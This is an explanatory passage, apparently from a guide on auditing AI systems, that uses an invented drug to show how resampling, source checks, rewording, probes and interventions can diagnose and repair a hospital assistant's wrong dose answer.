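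The safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories that make the most advanced models to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. They must also give evaluators adequate access, which may include activations and gradients where appropriate. But the chapter covers large-scale risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, so a hospital whose chatbot gets a dose wrong would normally have to negotiate access in its contract with the supplier.

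### Working through a false dose

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's language-model assistant for the maximum daily dose of norvaprine, an invented drug. The assistant answers 40 mg, but the correct maximum is 4 mg. The table gives invented results for five kinds of evidence, with the finding and the repair that each would support.

| Evidence | Result | What the auditor can write | Repair it supports |
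|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 40 mg in 50 of 50 replies | With this prompt and these settings, the assistant almost always answers 40 mg | None yet, but a consistency check will not catch this answer |
| Checking sources | The official label gives 4 mg, and no document in the prompt gives 40 mg | The answer is false, and the supplied documents did not state it | Supply the label with each question about doses |
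| Rewording | 4 mg in 14 of 20 replies when the question uses the brand name | The model can produce the right dose, and the drug's name affects whether it does | Add the brand name to the question, after testing other drugs |
| Probing | The probe flags the answer | The activations resemble those of known wrong answers | Send flagged answers to a pharmacist |
| Intervention | Changing one component gives 4 mg on 17 of 20 prompts, and equal changes elsewhere do so on 1 of 20 | This component contributes to the error on these prompts | Try an edit to the model, then test for side effects |

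If all 50 replies are "40 mg", the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the model gives that answer at least 94% of the time. The semantic entropy is 0, as it would be if the dose were right, so the auditor can't yet call the answer an error.

The auditor can check the official label to see whether the dose is correct, and should also check everything else in the prompt. If the hospital's system had retrieved an old leaflet that said 40 mg, the auditor could remove it and ask again. If the answer changed to 4 mg, that would show the leaflet had caused the error, and the hospital could fix the problem without changing the model.

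Software can help find the contradicting evidence. *HART* (Liang, 2026) takes a false passage, searches a collection of reference texts for the ones closest in meaning, and ranks them with a second model. It also assigns each passage an "error mechanism", such as overgeneralization or context leakage. Those labels come from text annotations, which a language model drafted and people corrected. They may be useful for sorting errors, but an auditor shouldn't report them as findings about the audited model's internals.

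Rewording the question gives the first real evidence about the cause. Suppose a similarly named drug, norvaprone, has a maximum dose of 40 mg. The auditor suspects that the model is confusing the two drugs and predicts, before running the test, that asking about norvaprine by its brand name will produce the correct dose more often. The model then gives the correct dose, 4 mg, in 14 of 20 replies. Some of these could be lucky guesses, since doses tend to be round numbers, so the auditor should ask the same question about several made-up brand names. If "4 mg" comes up about as often for those, the result is only weak evidence that the model was confusing the two drugs.

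If no wording had worked, the auditor could write that 20 attempts failed to elicit the right dose. Those failures would not show that the model has not encoded the dose, since Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have encoded.

An auditor who can only prompt the model can get this far, which may be enough for the hospital. Putting the drug's label in the prompt would probably help whether the model never learned the dose, learned a wrong one or confuses two drugs. The hospital would still have to test this fix, because a model can ignore a document in its prompt.

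The last two rows of the table require access to the model's activations. Suppose the probe flags 90% of false doses and 10% of correct ones, and 5% of the assistant's doses are false. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 45 false doses and 95 correct ones, so only about a third of the flagged answers would be wrong. A flag is therefore a good reason to have a pharmacist check the answer, but it isn't enough to diagnose a fault in the model. An unflagged answer could still be wrong. If the model is confusing two drugs, it may be recalling a real fact about norvaprone, and Cheang and colleagues found that probes do poorly on errors that resemble recall.

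The intervention supports a causal claim because the auditor made equally large changes elsewhere and they mostly failed. It doesn't show that the error is located in that component alone, since another component might have passed the same test. It also doesn't show where to edit the model, because tracing hardly helped Hase and colleagues choose a layer. Naseem lists side effects as a limitation of editing facts directly in the weights. Here the first side effect to look for is a change to the norvaprone dose. After the edit, the assistant should give 4 mg for norvaprine and still give 40 mg for norvaprone.
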